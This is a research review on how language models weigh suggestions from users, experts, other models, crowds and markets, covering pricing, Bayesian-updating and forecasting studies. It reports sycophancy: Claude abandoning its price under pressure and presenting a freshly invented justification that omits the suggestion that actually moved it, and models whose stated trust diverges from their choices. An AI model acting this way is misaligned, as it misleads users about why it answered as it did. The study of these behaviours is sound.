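Claude refused $10 much more often, adopting it in only 13% of conversations. Cohen and Hage-Youssef find the difference striking and describe the two prices as equally indefensible, but $160 is easier to defend. It falls within the brief's range for luxury shirts and would bring in $148 above cost on each sale, whereas the company would lose money on every shirt sold at $10. Claude could therefore make a case for $160, and it did so when pressed.

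### Complete switches and new justifications

An average weight describes these conversations poorly. After one challenge that attributed $160 to a previous analysis, Claude's average price was $89, which corresponds to a weight of 0.27. But Claude recommended exactly $160 in 24% of those conversations and stayed near its original price in most of the others, so a user would rarely have seen a recommendation of $89.

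Cohen and Hage-Youssef report the same split at $100, with very few answers in between, but their averages suggest that the split was less clean there, at least after the first challenge. Claude adopted the $100 in 63.6% of conversations and averaged about $91 overall, so its other answers must have averaged about $74. That is $10 above its blind average, so some of those answers must have moved partway toward $100.

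Switching at random also gives up the accuracy that averaging could gain, as it does for human judges.

When Claude changed its answer, it also rewrote its reasons. In one conversation it first recommended launching a shirt at $48, as a competitive price for a premium basic. The user then asked whether it was sure and said that an intern had suggested $160. Claude switched to $160 and moved the shirt into the luxury group, citing the cotton, the organic certification, the two-year guarantee and European production. It pointed out that the gross margin would be 92.5% and warned that $48 "risks commoditizing a genuinely differentiated product."

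All of those facts were in the brief when Claude recommended $48. The only new information was the intern's suggestion, which Claude doesn't mention in its justification. Someone who read only the final answer would take it for an independent argument for $160, though Claude does acknowledge that the price is riskier for a new brand.

### Which sources got the most weight

The same calculation can be done for each source. These are the weights for suggestions about 20% from the model's typical price, when the suggestion was in the first prompt:

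| Source | Claude, $52 | Claude, $78 | GPT, $47 | GPT, $70 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intern | 0.23 | 0.36 | 0.07 | 0.88 |
| Colleague | 0.41 | 0.41 | 0.31 | 0.90 |
| Direct manager | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.67 | 0.87 |
| Consulting firm | 0.56 | 0.38 | 0.33 | 0.82 |
| McKinsey | 0.68 | 0.59 | 0.76 | 0.85 |
| A previous analysis | 0.56 | 0.60 | 0.62 | 0.94 |
| Another language model | 0.31 | 0.32 | 0.40 | 0.88 |

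At both prices, Claude gave McKinsey's suggestion about twice as much weight as another language model's. It gave the suggestion from an anonymous previous analysis nearly as much weight as McKinsey's, perhaps because the word "analysis" implies that someone had done some work.

At $47, GPT's weights ranged from 0.07 for the intern to 0.76 for McKinsey, a wider range than Claude's at either price. At $70, the source made almost no difference. The $47 weights don't fit Cohen and Hage-Youssef's summary that GPT responds to the source mainly when the suggestion matches its own price. GPT may have raised its price for any source but lowered it only for one with some authority.

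The ranking also depended on timing. Another language model was among the least influential sources when Claude read the suggestion first. But after a challenge that suggested $100, Claude adopted that price in 79% of conversations when it came from another language model, 50% when it came from the manager and 43% when it came from the intern. A source's status mattered even less under repeated pressure. Based on the study's figures, Claude had adopted the intern's suggestion in about 76% of conversations and McKinsey's in about 67% after all five rounds at $160. A ranking of sources from one experiment therefore may not hold for the same model in a longer conversation.

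### Experts, friends and other models

Several other experiments used questions with known answers, which make it possible to tell when following a source was a mistake. *Who Do LLMs Trust?* gave four models 300 yes-or-no questions in each of three categories: reading comprehension, general knowledge requiring multi-step reasoning, and moral judgment. The prompt said that one, three, five or nine sources had all given the same answer, which was right half the time. The sources were friends of the user, experts or language models.

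When nine experts gave the wrong answer to a reading question, the models repeated it 36.5% of the time. They repeated wrong answers from nine other language models 16.0% of the time, and those from friends about as often. On their own, the models got 10 to 12% of these questions wrong, so wrong answers from other language models had little effect. On the moral questions, the models followed nine wrong experts 63.9% of the time.

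For Llama 3.3 70B, the researchers could also measure how the probabilities changed on the reading questions. Nine experts who were wrong shifted the model's log-odds by an average of 7.97, compared with 3.70 for nine language models and 2.31 for nine friends. If the model had been 99.9% sure of the right answer, those shifts would leave it 26%, 96% and 99% sure, respectively.

In a second experiment, a person and a language model gave conflicting suggestions. The tested models seldom changed their answers. When they did, they moved to the person's side 81 to 95% of the time if the person was an expert, depending on the kind of question. If the person was a friend, they moved to the language model's side more often. This suggests that the models gave more weight to a person's suggestion because of expertise, not simply because it came from a human.

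The label "expert" carried no information in this experiment, but the models had no way to detect that. If nine real experts were each right 80% of the time and made unrelated mistakes, their agreement would favour their answer by about 260,000 to 1. Following them would be sensible on most subjects, but it is harder to justify on the reading questions, where the model could check the answer against the passage in the prompt.

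In *Who Endorsed It?*, Mammen, Joswin and Venkitachalam (2026) varied the level of expertise in smaller steps. They gave eleven models multiple-choice questions in mathematics, law and medicine and added a line saying that a person of a certain rank thought the answer was, for example, B. Suggestions from higher-ranked people generally had more influence. One version of DeepSeek-R1 answered 54% of one set of medical questions correctly without a suggestion. A wrong answer from a first-year medical student lowered its accuracy by 2 percentage points, while a wrong answer from a board-certified physician lowered its accuracy by 36 points and made the model more confident. A right answer from the physician raised accuracy by 38 points.

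Whether this deference is harmful depends on how often the physician is right. If the model responded to the physician's suggestions in the same way and the physician were right on 80% of the questions, the model's accuracy would rise from 54% alone to about 78%, slightly below the physician's.

### A human's prediction beside a machine's

*Human aversion?* (Feng, Choudhary and Shrestha, 2025) reports a seemingly opposite result with GPT-4. In each round, the model received predictions from two sources and combined them into a final prediction. It also saw the true value from the previous round and how well each source had done. The sources could be two humans, two machine-learning algorithms, one of each, or two unlabeled sources, and the researchers varied which came first.

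The researchers measured each source's weight by how close the final prediction was to that source's prediction. If the sources predict 40 and 70 and the final prediction is 60, the second source gets 20/(20 + 10), or 67 points out of 100, and the first gets 33. This agrees with the usual weight as long as the final prediction lies between the two. If the final prediction were 80, the formula would still give the second source 80 points, even though the final prediction is higher than both sources' predictions.

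When both sources had fairly large errors, a prediction labeled as human got about 1.5 points less weight than an unlabeled one. The machine-learning label made no significant difference. With smaller errors, the human label reduced the weight by 1.2 points. Feng and colleagues call this human aversion, but the effect is small given that individual weights typically differed from the regression's prediction by 20 points.

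The 1.5 points may still understate how much GPT-4 penalizes a human source paired with an algorithm. The two weights in a round always add up to 100, so two human sources average 50 each regardless of any penalty. The regression appears to include those rounds, which would pull the estimated penalty toward zero. Using only the mixed pairs would give a better estimate.

### Stated trust and actual choices

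Feng and colleagues also asked GPT-4 to score its trust in each source. In the rounds with larger errors, labeling a source as human lowered the weight GPT-4 gave it but had no significant effect on its trust score. In the rounds with smaller errors, GPT-4 gave both humans and algorithms lower trust scores than unlabeled sources, but it gave less weight only to the humans. Both the trust scores and the weights fell when a source's last prediction had been far off. The trust scores therefore matched GPT-4's behaviour better in response to a source's performance than in response to its label.

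Bo, Mok and Anderson (2026) compared ratings with choices in *Language Models Exhibit Inconsistent Biases Towards Algorithmic Agents and Human Experts*. In mid-2024, they asked eight models to rate their trust in a human expert and in an algorithm on 27 tasks, such as diagnosing a disease or recommending music. Every model rated the human expert higher on average, by 5 to 31 points out of 100.

The same models then had to bet $100 on either the human or the algorithm. They first saw ten past predictions from each, and the outcomes. One source was 90% accurate and the other 50%, and the algorithm was the more accurate one in half the trials. A model that followed the records would therefore have bet on the algorithm half the time. When the task was to predict students' performance, the models bet on it 70% of the time. They showed no such preference between two algorithms with different names.

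The models rated their trust without seeing any record of performance, so a model could reasonably trust cardiologists in general and still bet on an algorithm that had outperformed one. But that can't explain why many models also bet on the algorithm when the human had the better record, since their stated trust and the evidence then both favoured the human.

Bo and colleagues repeated both experiments in January 2026 with six newer models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and got different results. Their regressions imply that when the human had the better record, the smaller model from each developer bet on the human about 31% of the time in 2024 and 93% in 2026. Some preference for algorithms may remain, but it was no longer statistically significant. The average gap in stated trust nearly disappeared, though the models now gave the higher rating to the algorithm more often than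 to the human. The mismatch between stated trust and bets reversed, with stated trust now leaning further toward algorithms.

In both periods, a model's stated trust did not reliably match its behavior. To see how much their estimate influenced an answer, a user can compare it with the model's answer in a new conversation that leaves the estimate out, which is more reliable than the model's own account.

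### Why the experiments disagree

The results on human sources conflict less than they seem to, because the experiments used different labels. In *Who Do LLMs Trust?*, the models that deferred to people deferred to experts, and they gave friends no more influence than they gave language models. Feng and colleagues called their source simply a human. They suggest that calling the person an expert would reduce the penalty, but they didn't test this. The label for the machine matters too. When Bo and colleagues asked models for trust ratings in 2024, the models rated an "expert algorithm" above a plain "algorithm" and an "LLM agent" below it.

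The models also had different information about how good the sources were. When a model has no record of a source's performance, a label like "expert" is the only clue and can reasonably have a large effect. GPT-4 was given each source's performance in the previous round, so a label could add less information. In Feng and colleagues' data, an extra 5.3 units of error in the previous round reduced a source's weight as much as being human did.

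The tasks also differed. The yes-or-no experiments tested whether experts changed the model's own answer. GPT-4 was instead combining two other parties' predictions, so a lower weight for the human only means that the other source got more. Both results could be true of the same model, because an adviser could have a large influence on the model's own estimate and still get slightly less than half the weight beside a second adviser.

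Finally, the models come from different years, and the reversal that Bo and colleagues found took about 18 months. Testing one current model with the same numbers under all of these labels, with and without a track record, would show how much of the disagreement comes from differences in experimental design.

### The user as a source

Most of these experiments attributed suggestions to third parties, but Kumar and Chopra (2026), in *Authority Bias in Language Models*, compared a third party with the user. They added a wrong answer to trivia questions that a model could answer. One version attributed the wrong answer to "the verified source". In the other, the user claimed to be a domain expert and said they were pretty sure of it.

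The verified source made all the models except Gemini 3.1 Pro, seven of the eight, abandon 45 to 88% of their correct answers. The user had less influence on most models. In a test of which answer the model gave a higher probability, the open model GPT-OSS 20B favoured the wrong one on 75% of questions when the source suggested it and on 25% when the user did. For Qwen3.5 27B, the figures were 72% and 52%.

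This is partly a difference in stated reliability, since "verified" implies that someone has checked the answer and "pretty sure" implies some doubt. Kumar and Chopra also ran a version that kept the claim's wording the same and changed only the description of the speaker. A gap of 20 to 50 percentage points remained in three models, but one speaker was still described as "a verified expert source" and the other only as the user.

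Kumar and Chopra also found signs that deference to a user and deference to a named source work partly separately inside the models. For each kind, they calculated the average difference in internal activity between prompts with and without the wrong suggestion, then removed that pattern while the model answered. In Qwen3.5, removing the source pattern reduced agreement with the source by 70 percentage points and agreement with the user by 17. Removing the user pattern reduced agreement with the source by 11 points and agreement with the user by 42. Training a model to defer less to its users may therefore leave it just as likely to follow a source that a user quotes. They didn't test whether the altered models could still benefit from a source that was right.

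A model usually can't check who a number came from. In the pricing study, Claude gave a $78 suggestion a weight of 0.36 when it came from an intern and 0.59 when it came from McKinsey. A user could therefore make their own guess more influential just by putting McKinsey's name on it.

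## Experiments that compare a model's revision with Bayes' rule

Some experiments, unlike the pricing study, have a correct answer for how much the model should revise its confidence. Experimenters ask the model questions with two possible answers and tell it how often its advisor is right. Bayes' rule then gives how confident the model should be after hearing the advice.

### The correct response to yes-or-no advice

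Suppose a model gives a bill an 80% chance of passing, and an advisor who is right on 70% of such questions says it will fail. The advisor would say "fail" 30% of the time if the bill were going to pass and 70% of the time if it weren't, so the advice multiplies the model's starting odds of 80 to 20 by 30/70. The new odds are 12 to 7, so the model should lower its estimate to 63% but still predict that the bill will pass. If the advisor had agreed, the model should have raised its estimate to 90%.

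A model should generally switch to an advisor's answer only if the advisor's accuracy is higher than the model's confidence in its own answer. The correct change in percentage points depends on the model's initial confidence. Disagreement from the same advisor should lower that confidence from 60% to 39%, but only from 99% to just under 98%, although both are drops of 0.85 in log-odds.

### The two-turn experiment

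Kumaran and colleagues ran this test mainly on Gemma 3 12B, a small open model from Google. In the first turn, the model answers a question, such as whether the latitude of Ban Pa Sak is 16.8 or 25.3. In the second turn, it reads an answer attributed to another language model and gives a final answer.

The researchers invented the advising model, so they could choose its answers and stated accuracy. Its advice agreed with Gemma's first answer, contradicted it or was blanked out. Its stated accuracy ranged from 50%, which is no better than guessing, to 100%. The researchers also either left Gemma's first answer visible or replaced it with "xx". Gemma answered 2,000 questions in each of the 36 resulting combinations.

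The researchers read Gemma's confidence from the probabilities it assigned to "a" and "b" as the next piece of text, since Gemma never stated its confidence. These probabilities were too extreme, so the researchers made them less extreme to match, as closely as possible, how often Gemma was right on 40,000 other questions.

Across all kinds of advice, Gemma changed its answer in 32.5% of cases when its first answer was hidden and in 13.1% when it was visible. After opposing advice, the figures were 85.0% and 39.2%. When its first answer was visible and the advice was missing or agreed with it, Gemma never changed its answer.

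For the hidden condition, the researchers also estimated how confident Gemma had to be at first to keep its answer at least half the time after opposing advice:

| Advisor's stated accuracy | Confidence needed under Bayes' rule | Confidence Gemma needed |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 77% |
| 60% | 60% | 92% |
| 70% | 70% | 96% |

So if Gemma was 80% sure of an answer and an advisor with 70% accuracy disagreed, Gemma would usually switch when it should have kept its answer. The first row is the clearest evidence of a mistake, because Gemma responded to an advisor that was only guessing as if it were right about 77% of the time.

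With its first answer hidden, Gemma changed its confidence in response to opposing advice by an average of 2.58 times the Bayesian amount, the figure mentioned earlier. Agreeing advice raised its confidence by 1.10 times the Bayesian amount. The ratios for opposing and agreeing advice were 3.40 and 1.26 for the larger Gemma 3 27B, and 2.44 and 1.08 for GPT-4o.

These ratios have the same weakness as the weight of advice, because the denominator, here the correct change in confidence, can be tiny. If a model is 99% sure and an advisor with 70% accuracy disagrees, the model's confidence should drop by 1.3 points, so a drop of 13 points counts as a tenfold overreaction. The average gap between the actual and correct changes, in percentage points, is steadier, and it also shows a large overreaction.

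### How a model can be both stubborn and too easily moved

This table shows how far each model's final confidence in its first answer was above or below the Bayesian figure, in percentage points:

| Model | Answer hidden, no advice | Answer hidden, opposing advice | Answer visible, no advice | Answer visible, opposing advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 0 | −30 | +21 | +9 |
| Gemma 3 27B | −8 | −34 | +14 | +1 |
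| GPT-4o | −15 | −31 | +14 | −25 |

Seeing its own answer makes a model more confident, although the answer adds no new information. Opposing advice makes it less confident than it should be. A user notices whichever error is larger in that conversation.

In Gemma 3 27B, the two errors almost cancel when the answer is visible, so anyone testing only that condition would conclude that the model weighs contrary advice almost perfectly. In GPT-4o, the advice has a much stronger effect. With its answer visible, GPT-4o switched in under 1% of cases without advice and in 84% after opposing advice, much as Claude gave up its price when a user asked "Are you sure?" The second prompt itself may explain some of GPT-4o's shortfall in confidence, which was already 15 points when it got no advice and couldn't see its answer.

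Kumaran and colleagues then tested one possible cause of the pull toward a visible first answer, that Gemma simply copied what was on the page. They asked it which of two numbers was even, and in some runs they replaced its correct answer with the wrong one. Gemma changed the wrong answer 74.5% of the time but its own correct answer only 8.8% of the time, so its final answer still depended on the question.

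In another control, the prompt attributed the visible answer to a different language model, and the pull disappeared. Gemma gave a different final answer in 33% of cases when it could see the attributed answer and in 31% when it couldn't. This is evidence against anchoring as the main cause, since an anchor should have an effect whoever supplied it. The pull looks more like the human habit of favouring one's own estimate. However, the prompt also said the other model's accuracy was unknown, which gave Gemma a reason to disregard the answer.

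A user who asks for the model's answer first and then disagrees has to overcome the model's tendency to keep that answer, which they would avoid by giving their view in the opening message.

### What the two-turn experiment leaves open

The Bayesian benchmark treats the advisor's mistakes as unrelated to the model's, but the prompt described the advisor as trained on exactly the same dataset. Suppose the advisor is right on 80% of the questions the model gets right and on 30% of those it gets wrong. If the model is right 80% of the time, the advisor's overall accuracy is still 70%. But when they disagree, the model is right 73% of the time, compared with 63% if their mistakes were unrelated. If Gemma had accounted for the shared training, it should have revised its answers even less than the benchmark prescribes.

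The models were also fairly old, and they mostly answered with a letter without reasoning first. OpenAI's o1-preview, which reasons before answering, changed its answer in 42.6% of cases when that answer was hidden and 18.1% when it was visible, so reasoning didn't remove the tendency to keep a visible answer. The researchers had no access to o1-preview's output probabilities, so they couldn't compare its confidence with Bayes' rule.

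Most importantly, the advisor was a fictitious AI that gave no reasons, whereas a user may be a clinician arguing for a diagnosis. Kumaran and colleagues suggest that training on human ratings may have made the models too deferential to contrary advice. They doubt that sycophancy is the whole explanation, because they would expect a sycophantic model to overreact to agreement as well. The experiment can't show whether they are right, because no user expressed an opinion in it.

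### Newer models and explicit reasoning

Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, tested whether models can apply Bayes' rule when they have all the numbers. A model had to identify an invented protein from a list of eight. The prompt gave the starting probability of each protein, the chances of each experimental result and the results so far. None of the five models tested without reasoning updated accurately, although the newer ones often picked the most likely protein. The three models that also had a reasoning mode came close to the exact answer when they used it, and their remaining errors were mostly in arithmetic.

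In a harder version, the calculation had no exact formula. Gemini 2.5 Pro identified simulation as the method needed, but made up the output when it had no way to run one. When it could run Python code, it came close to the correct answer.

So a reasoning model that knows an advisor's accuracy can probably work out the 63% in the first example. This is less reassuring about ordinary conversations, where a user says "I think it'll fail" and the model has to estimate how reliable the user is.

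Shapira and colleagues gave current models a source with a stated accuracy of 20%, 50% or 90%. The source always endorsed a wrong answer to a multiple-choice question that the model had answered correctly. GPT-5.6 Terra and Luna, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5 all followed the source more often as its stated accuracy rose. This is the right direction under Bayes' rule, but the researchers didn't calculate how often each model should have switched answers.

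Under Bayes' rule, the model should sometimes have switched to the source's answer. Suppose a question has ten options, and the model gives its own answer a 95% probability and the source's answer 3%. If the source's stated accuracy is 90% and its mistakes are spread evenly over the other options, the probability of the source's answer rises to 71%, so the model should switch. If the stated accuracy is 50%, the model's own answer still has a 77% chance of being right. A model that never switched on these questions would have scored perfectly, but it would have ignored good evidence.

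Other recent tests have found that some models revise their conclusions too little. *DERELAB* (2026) examined conclusions that hold by default but can fail when new facts arrive. In 17 of 19 combinations of model and type of reasoning, the model showed a significant bias toward its existing conclusion. Several models correctly said that a new fact weakened the conclusion but still affirmed the conclusion. Extended reasoning suppressed the bias in Qwen3 32B. Kumaran and colleagues had found no such bias, possibly because a flat contradiction from another model is harder to overlook than a fact whose consequences the model has to work out.

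*Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) followed Llama 3.1 70B through repeated games and found that the model's early updates were about the right size, but its later ones were too small. A model that overreacts to a user's first objection may therefore underreact to good evidence much later in the conversation.

### BASIL: a benchmark from the model's own estimates

A user's accuracy is usually unknown. BASIL, a method from Atwell and colleagues, instead checks whether a model's probabilities are consistent with one another. The researchers apply it to forecasts of how conversations will end, and to moral and cultural judgments, which may have no agreed answer.

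Suppose the task is to predict whether a negotiation will end in a deal, and the new evidence is that the buyer has raised their offer. The researchers ask the model for:

- the probability of a deal before the evidence, say 60%
- the probability of a higher offer if there will be a deal, say 50%
- the probability of a higher offer if there won't be, say 25%
- the probability of a deal given the higher offer

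The experiments also ask how likely the evidence is overall, although the first three answers already determine this. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior odds of 60 to 40 by the likelihood ratio of 50 to 25, which gives odds of 3 to 1, so the fourth answer should be 75%. If the model says 85%, it has overreacted by 10 percentage points according to its own estimates.

The researchers then repeat the fourth question in two versions, one adding that a third party expects a deal and the other that the user does. They measure sycophancy as the difference between the two answers. For Claude Haiku 4.5, averaged over five answers per question, the user's opinion moved the log-odds by 0.18 and the third party's by 0.06. Starting from 50%, these shifts would raise the probability to about 54% and 52%.

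The models were inconsistent before the user gave an opinion. When the researchers asked directly for a probability, the typical gap between a model's answer and the figure Bayes' rule gave from its own probabilities ranged from 20 points for GPT-4o mini to 45 for Mistral 7B. Adding the user's opinion widened the typical gap for some models and narrowed it for others, by less than 10 points in each case. For these mostly small models, sycophancy was a smaller problem than poor handling of probabilities.

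Atwell and colleagues also report that the user's opinion increased the error when a model had already overreacted and usually reduced it when the model had underreacted. The first result was guaranteed because they counted only cases in which the opinion pushed the estimate further up, and raising an estimate that is already too high makes it worse. The second result doesn't show that the models handled the opinion well, because a model that says 65% when its own figures imply 75% gets closer to 75% even if it raises its estimate only to please the user.

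A more basic problem with using this benchmark for advice is that the 75% accounts for the higher offer but not for the user's opinion, so the method counts any response to that opinion as a departure from the benchmark. If the user is the seller and knows what price they will accept, the model should move beyond 75%.

### When the user gives a probability

Applying Bayes' rule to a user's estimate of "about 40%" requires knowing how often the user gives that estimate when the event happens and when it doesn't. Suppose the user says "about 40%" for 10% of the bills that pass and 15% of the bills that fail. The estimate should then multiply the model's odds that a bill will pass by 10/15, so a model that started at 70% should move to 61%. This differs from adopting the user's number or averaging the two numbers with weights chosen in advance.

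None of these experiments gives a model both a user's probability and the record needed for this calculation. Botas and colleagues come closest to supplying the user's probability. In their test of 349 claims, AI judges convert the belief expressed in each prompt into a probability. The researchers chose claims on which a user was unlikely to know anything the model didn't, and they removed prompts that contained new evidence, so the right weight for the user's opinion should be close to zero.

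In August 2026, the weight in ordinary conversation was 0.01 for Claude Fable 5, 0.07 for GPT-5.6 Sol, 0.16 for Gemini 3.7 Flash and 0.28 for GLM-5.2. If a user's apparent belief rose from 50% to 90%, a model with a weight of 0.28 would go from 50% to 65%, and one with a weight of 0.07 would go to 54%.

The weights were higher when the user assigned a task that took the claim for granted, such as writing a report based on it. They rose to 0.19 for Claude Fable 5 and 0.70 for GLM-5.2, even though the researchers kept only tasks where the claim's truth mattered. A user who asks for a budget based on their sales forecast may therefore get less resistance than one who asks whether the forecast is right. As Botas and colleagues acknowledge, a model that never revised its answer could also score well, because the test doesn't include users with good evidence.

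### Whether a model's probabilities are beliefs

One objection to these experiments is that the probabilities a model outputs may not represent its beliefs. It might output "70%" because that figure is common in writing, in which case Bayes' rule would not apply.

Atwell and colleagues reply that they make no claim about the model's internal states, and they call the probabilities "behavioral commitments". If a model's estimate rises from 70% to 95% after the user gives an opinion and no other evidence, the user gets a different answer whatever happened inside the model. This is a good reply for advice, since people act on the answers they get.

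Comparing a model's revision with Bayes' rule assumes that its separate answers come from one consistent set of probabilities. Filbry and colleagues tested models' consistency by asking about related events. For example, a film can't be more likely to score at least 95% with critics than at least 90%. When the researchers asked in separate conversations, most models broke rules of this kind more than half the time. Within a single conversation, Gemini 2.5 Pro broke them in 10% of cases and Gemma 4 31B in one case out of 30. Researchers who collect a model's probabilities in separate conversations will therefore mistake some of this inconsistency for bad updating.

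The benchmark also depends on how sensible the model's other estimates are. *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy* (2026) tested GPT-4o and Claude on a scenario about whether a person was a doctor or a nurse. After learning who had performed surgery, both models revised their estimates in the right direction. But their estimates of how strongly surgery pointed to a doctor were so extreme that the Bayesian answer was practically 100%. A model that matched this answer would be consistent with its own estimates, but that wouldn't show that it judges uncertain evidence well.

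Studies disagree about how well a model's reasoning matches its final choice. In *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026), a second model read the first model's reasoning and estimated which options it considered best. These estimates agreed well with the first model's choices. *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (2026) reports cases in which the final answer is the opposite of the conclusion reached in the reasoning. Checking only the reasoning could therefore miss a model that gives in to the user in its final answer.

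### Training models to update correctly

Atwell and colleagues tried to correct models' probabilities after the fact. They adjusted the starting probabilities to match real outcomes, then multiplied the later odds by the same factor as the starting odds. This reduced the average error in percentage points, but it can't improve how a model weighs evidence. If the 60% in the negotiation example should have been 50%, the correction changes the model's 85% to 79% and the Bayesian 75% to 67%. The model's odds are still 1.9 times the Bayesian odds.

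As another remedy, they retrained the 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2. They trained one version on 600 of the model's own most consistent answers and another on pairs of answers in which the one closer to the Bayesian figure counted as better. Both methods reduced inconsistency.

The effect on sycophancy was less clear. When the researchers asked for a single direct answer, the user's opinion originally moved the log-odds by 1.16, and a third party's hardly moved them. After the first kind of training, the user's opinion moved them by 0.78 and a third party's by 0.66. The gap narrowed largely because the model now followed third parties too. Averaged over five answers, the user's total influence rose with this training, from 0.51 to 0.77. The training on pairs reduced the user's total influence on both measures.

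*Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow* (Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues, 2026) compares two versions of Gemma 2 9B trained to recommend flights. The model makes recommendations over five rounds and is told after each round which flight the user preferred. One version was trained on users' actual choices, and the other on the recommendations of an ideal Bayesian assistant, which were sometimes wrong. The version trained on the assistant's recommendations agreed with the assistant 84% of the time, compared with 69% for the version trained on users' choices.

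The assistant's imperfect answers make better training material, probably because they show what the evidence so far supports, whereas a user's early choices depend on preferences nobody could have inferred yet. When the researchers transferred internal activity representing beliefs from the Bayesian-trained model to the other model, the latter's recommendations improved but remained worse than the Bayesian-trained model's. The training therefore seems to have improved both the model's beliefs and how it uses them.

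Training a model this way to handle advice would require examples with users who range from careless to expert, and the correct response to each. If the user were always wrong, the model would mostly learn to ignore people. Shapira and colleagues found signs of this problem when they added questions the models had answered incorrectly and had the user or a credible source suggest the right answer. Across equal numbers of right and wrong suggestions, Claude Sonnet 5 adopted 78% of those from the user and 98% of those from the source. Claude Opus 5 adopted 21% and 27%, so it was better at resisting users but also rejected many correct suggestions.

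Instructions meant to reduce sycophancy had a similar drawback. They mentioned only the user, but the more they reduced agreement with users, the more they tended to reduce agreement with credible sources. In two small open models, the researchers also zeroed 1,000 of the billions of internal weights, chosen only because they supported sycophantic answers. General abilities stayed about the same, but the models also accepted fewer corrections from reliable sources.

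## Forecasting tests in which the model sees human forecasts

Forecasting tests use real human forecasts, whereas the experiments with Bayes' rule used invented advisors. Once the outcome is known, researchers can score the forecasts a model made before and after seeing the human forecast. That forecast is a crowd's median or a market price, so the model usually gets much better advice than a single user could give.

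### GPT-4 and Claude 2 see a crowd's median

Schoenegger, Tuminauskaite and colleagues (2024) report an early test in *Wisdom of the Silicon Crowd*. They used 31 yes-or-no questions, such as whether Bitcoin would reach $40,000 before the new year, from a tournament that ran on the forecasting site Metaculus from October 2023 to January 2024. GPT-4 and Claude 2 each answered every question three times, giving a range whose midpoint counted as the forecast. In a second message, the researchers gave the model the median forecast of the human participants and invited it to revise. They also told it that single forecasters rarely beat a crowd, but that crowds are sometimes wrong.

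| Forecast | Brier score, GPT-4 | Brier score, Claude 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Blind | 0.17 | 0.22 |
| After seeing the crowd's median | 0.14 | 0.15 |
| Plain average of the blind forecast and the median | 0.13 | 0.14 |

Answering 50% every time would score 0.25. Seeing the human median improved the models' scores by 17 to 28%, but a plain average of the model's initial forecast and the human median was more accurate, and the difference was statistically significant for both models.

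It is harder to say whether the models moved too little or too far, because Schoenegger and colleagues don't report a weight of advice or the crowd's own score in this experiment. The models revised more when the median was further away, with correlations of 0.88 and 0.87, but these correlations don't show what fraction of the distance the models moved. The correlation would be 1 for a model that always moved 20% of the way and for one that always moved 80%.

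The formula for the best weight helps here. It can be rewritten using only the two Brier scores and the mean squared gap between the two sets of forecasts:

best weight on the crowd = 1/2 + (model's score − crowd's score) / (2 × mean squared gap)

If the crowd alone scored 0.12, GPT-4's results fit a steady weight of about 0.33 on the crowd's forecast, while the best weight was about 0.92. If the crowd scored 0.16, GPT-4's results fit a weight of either 0.27 or 0.81, and the best weight was about 0.54. The crowd's forecasts from the first days of each question scored 0.19, but the models saw later, more accurate ones. If the crowd alone did at least as well as the plain average, the only steady weight that fits is below 0.5.

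The more likely explanation is therefore that the models moved too little toward the median, though varying its weight poorly from question to question could also have reduced accuracy. The models' own forecasts and reasons were still in the conversation when they received the median, and Kumaran and colleagues found that seeing their first answer makes models stick to it.

The models also became more certain when the human median fell inside the range they had already given. On average, GPT-4 narrowed its range from 17.8 to 14.2 percentage points, and Claude 2 from 11.7 to 8.3. Narrowing the range is reasonable if the crowd used at least some evidence that the model had not.

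### Market prices in the prompt

Later tests often use prediction markets, where people trade contracts that pay $1 if an event happens. A price of 80 cents implies a probability of about 80%.

*LLM-as-a-Prophet* (Yang, Mahns and colleagues, 2025) describes Prophet Arena, a benchmark built on the prediction market Kalshi. Each model gets the same news articles and the latest market prices, then forecasts the outcome. Across 1,367 events, about three quarters of them in sports, the market price had a Brier score of 0.187 (lower is better). GPT-5 scored 0.184, and the other four models the paper highlights scored between 0.189 and 0.219. Most models did about as well as the market price they were shown, or slightly worse.

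The models' forecasts mostly tracked the market price, but they hedged when the price implied near certainty. Llama 4 Scout hedged most and rarely gave a probability close to 100%, even when the price was that high. Mild hedging adds little to the expected Brier score. If an event is 97% likely, a forecast of 90% adds 0.07², or about 0.005. Some hedging may have been justified, since all five models' probabilities matched the actual frequencies better than the prices did. Yang and colleagues also compared forecasts with prices only for outcomes that came true, which makes any caution look like a mistake.

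On a sample of 100 events, the models did worst when they saw neither news nor prices and best when they saw both. Adding news to prices improved average accuracy only slightly. It mainly made the models' scores more alike.

The market price deserved more weight as the outcome approached. Several models were more accurate than the market well in advance, but the market was more accurate in the final hours because traders reacted to breaking news faster than the models did.

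### Fitting the best weight to the outcomes

With enough resolved questions, a researcher can work out which weight would have been best. Alur, Stadie and colleagues (2025), in *AIA Forecaster*, did this for a system that searches the news, makes several independent forecasts and reconciles them. They looked for the mixture of the system's forecast and the market price that gave the lowest Brier score. They scored the mixture on questions left out of the fitting so that the result would not be inflated.

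| | Liquid markets | ForecastBench market questions |
|---|---|---|
| System alone | 0.126 | 0.075 |
| Market price alone | 0.111 | 0.097 |
| Fitted mixture | 0.106 | 0.079 |
| Weight on the price | 0.67 | 0.14 |

The first column covers 1,610 forecasts on 322 liquid markets (those with a reasonable amount of trading). The system was less accurate than the market price, but the fitted mixture gave the system's forecast a third of the weight and was more accurate than either alone. These figures imply that the system and the market typically differed by about 21 percentage points, and that a plain average of the two would have scored about 0.107, almost as good as the fitted mixture.

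The second column covers 76 questions from ForecastBench, a benchmark that regularly adds new forecasting questions. On these questions, the mixture did no better than the system alone, and Alur and colleagues conclude that the price added no information to their system's forecasts. But in another of their experiments on the same kind of questions, including the price in the prompt improved the system's score from 0.085 to 0.075. The forecasts in the mixture therefore seem to have already reflected the price, in which case the result means only that adding it a second time didn't help.

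The improvement from 0.085 to 0.075 is also a hint that newer systems weight a crowd better than GPT-4 and Claude 2 did, though the evidence is weak because there were so few questions. If the blind forecasts and the price again differed by about 21 points, a plain average of the two would have scored 0.079.

### An agent with and without the crowd's estimate

Murphy (2026), in *Agentic Forecasting using Sequential Bayesian Updating of Linguistic Beliefs*, tested an agent based on Gemini 3.1 Pro. The agent searches the web in up to ten steps and keeps a running probability with a summary of the evidence. The test included 200 ForecastBench questions that came with a crowd estimate, either a market price or the Metaculus community's forecast.

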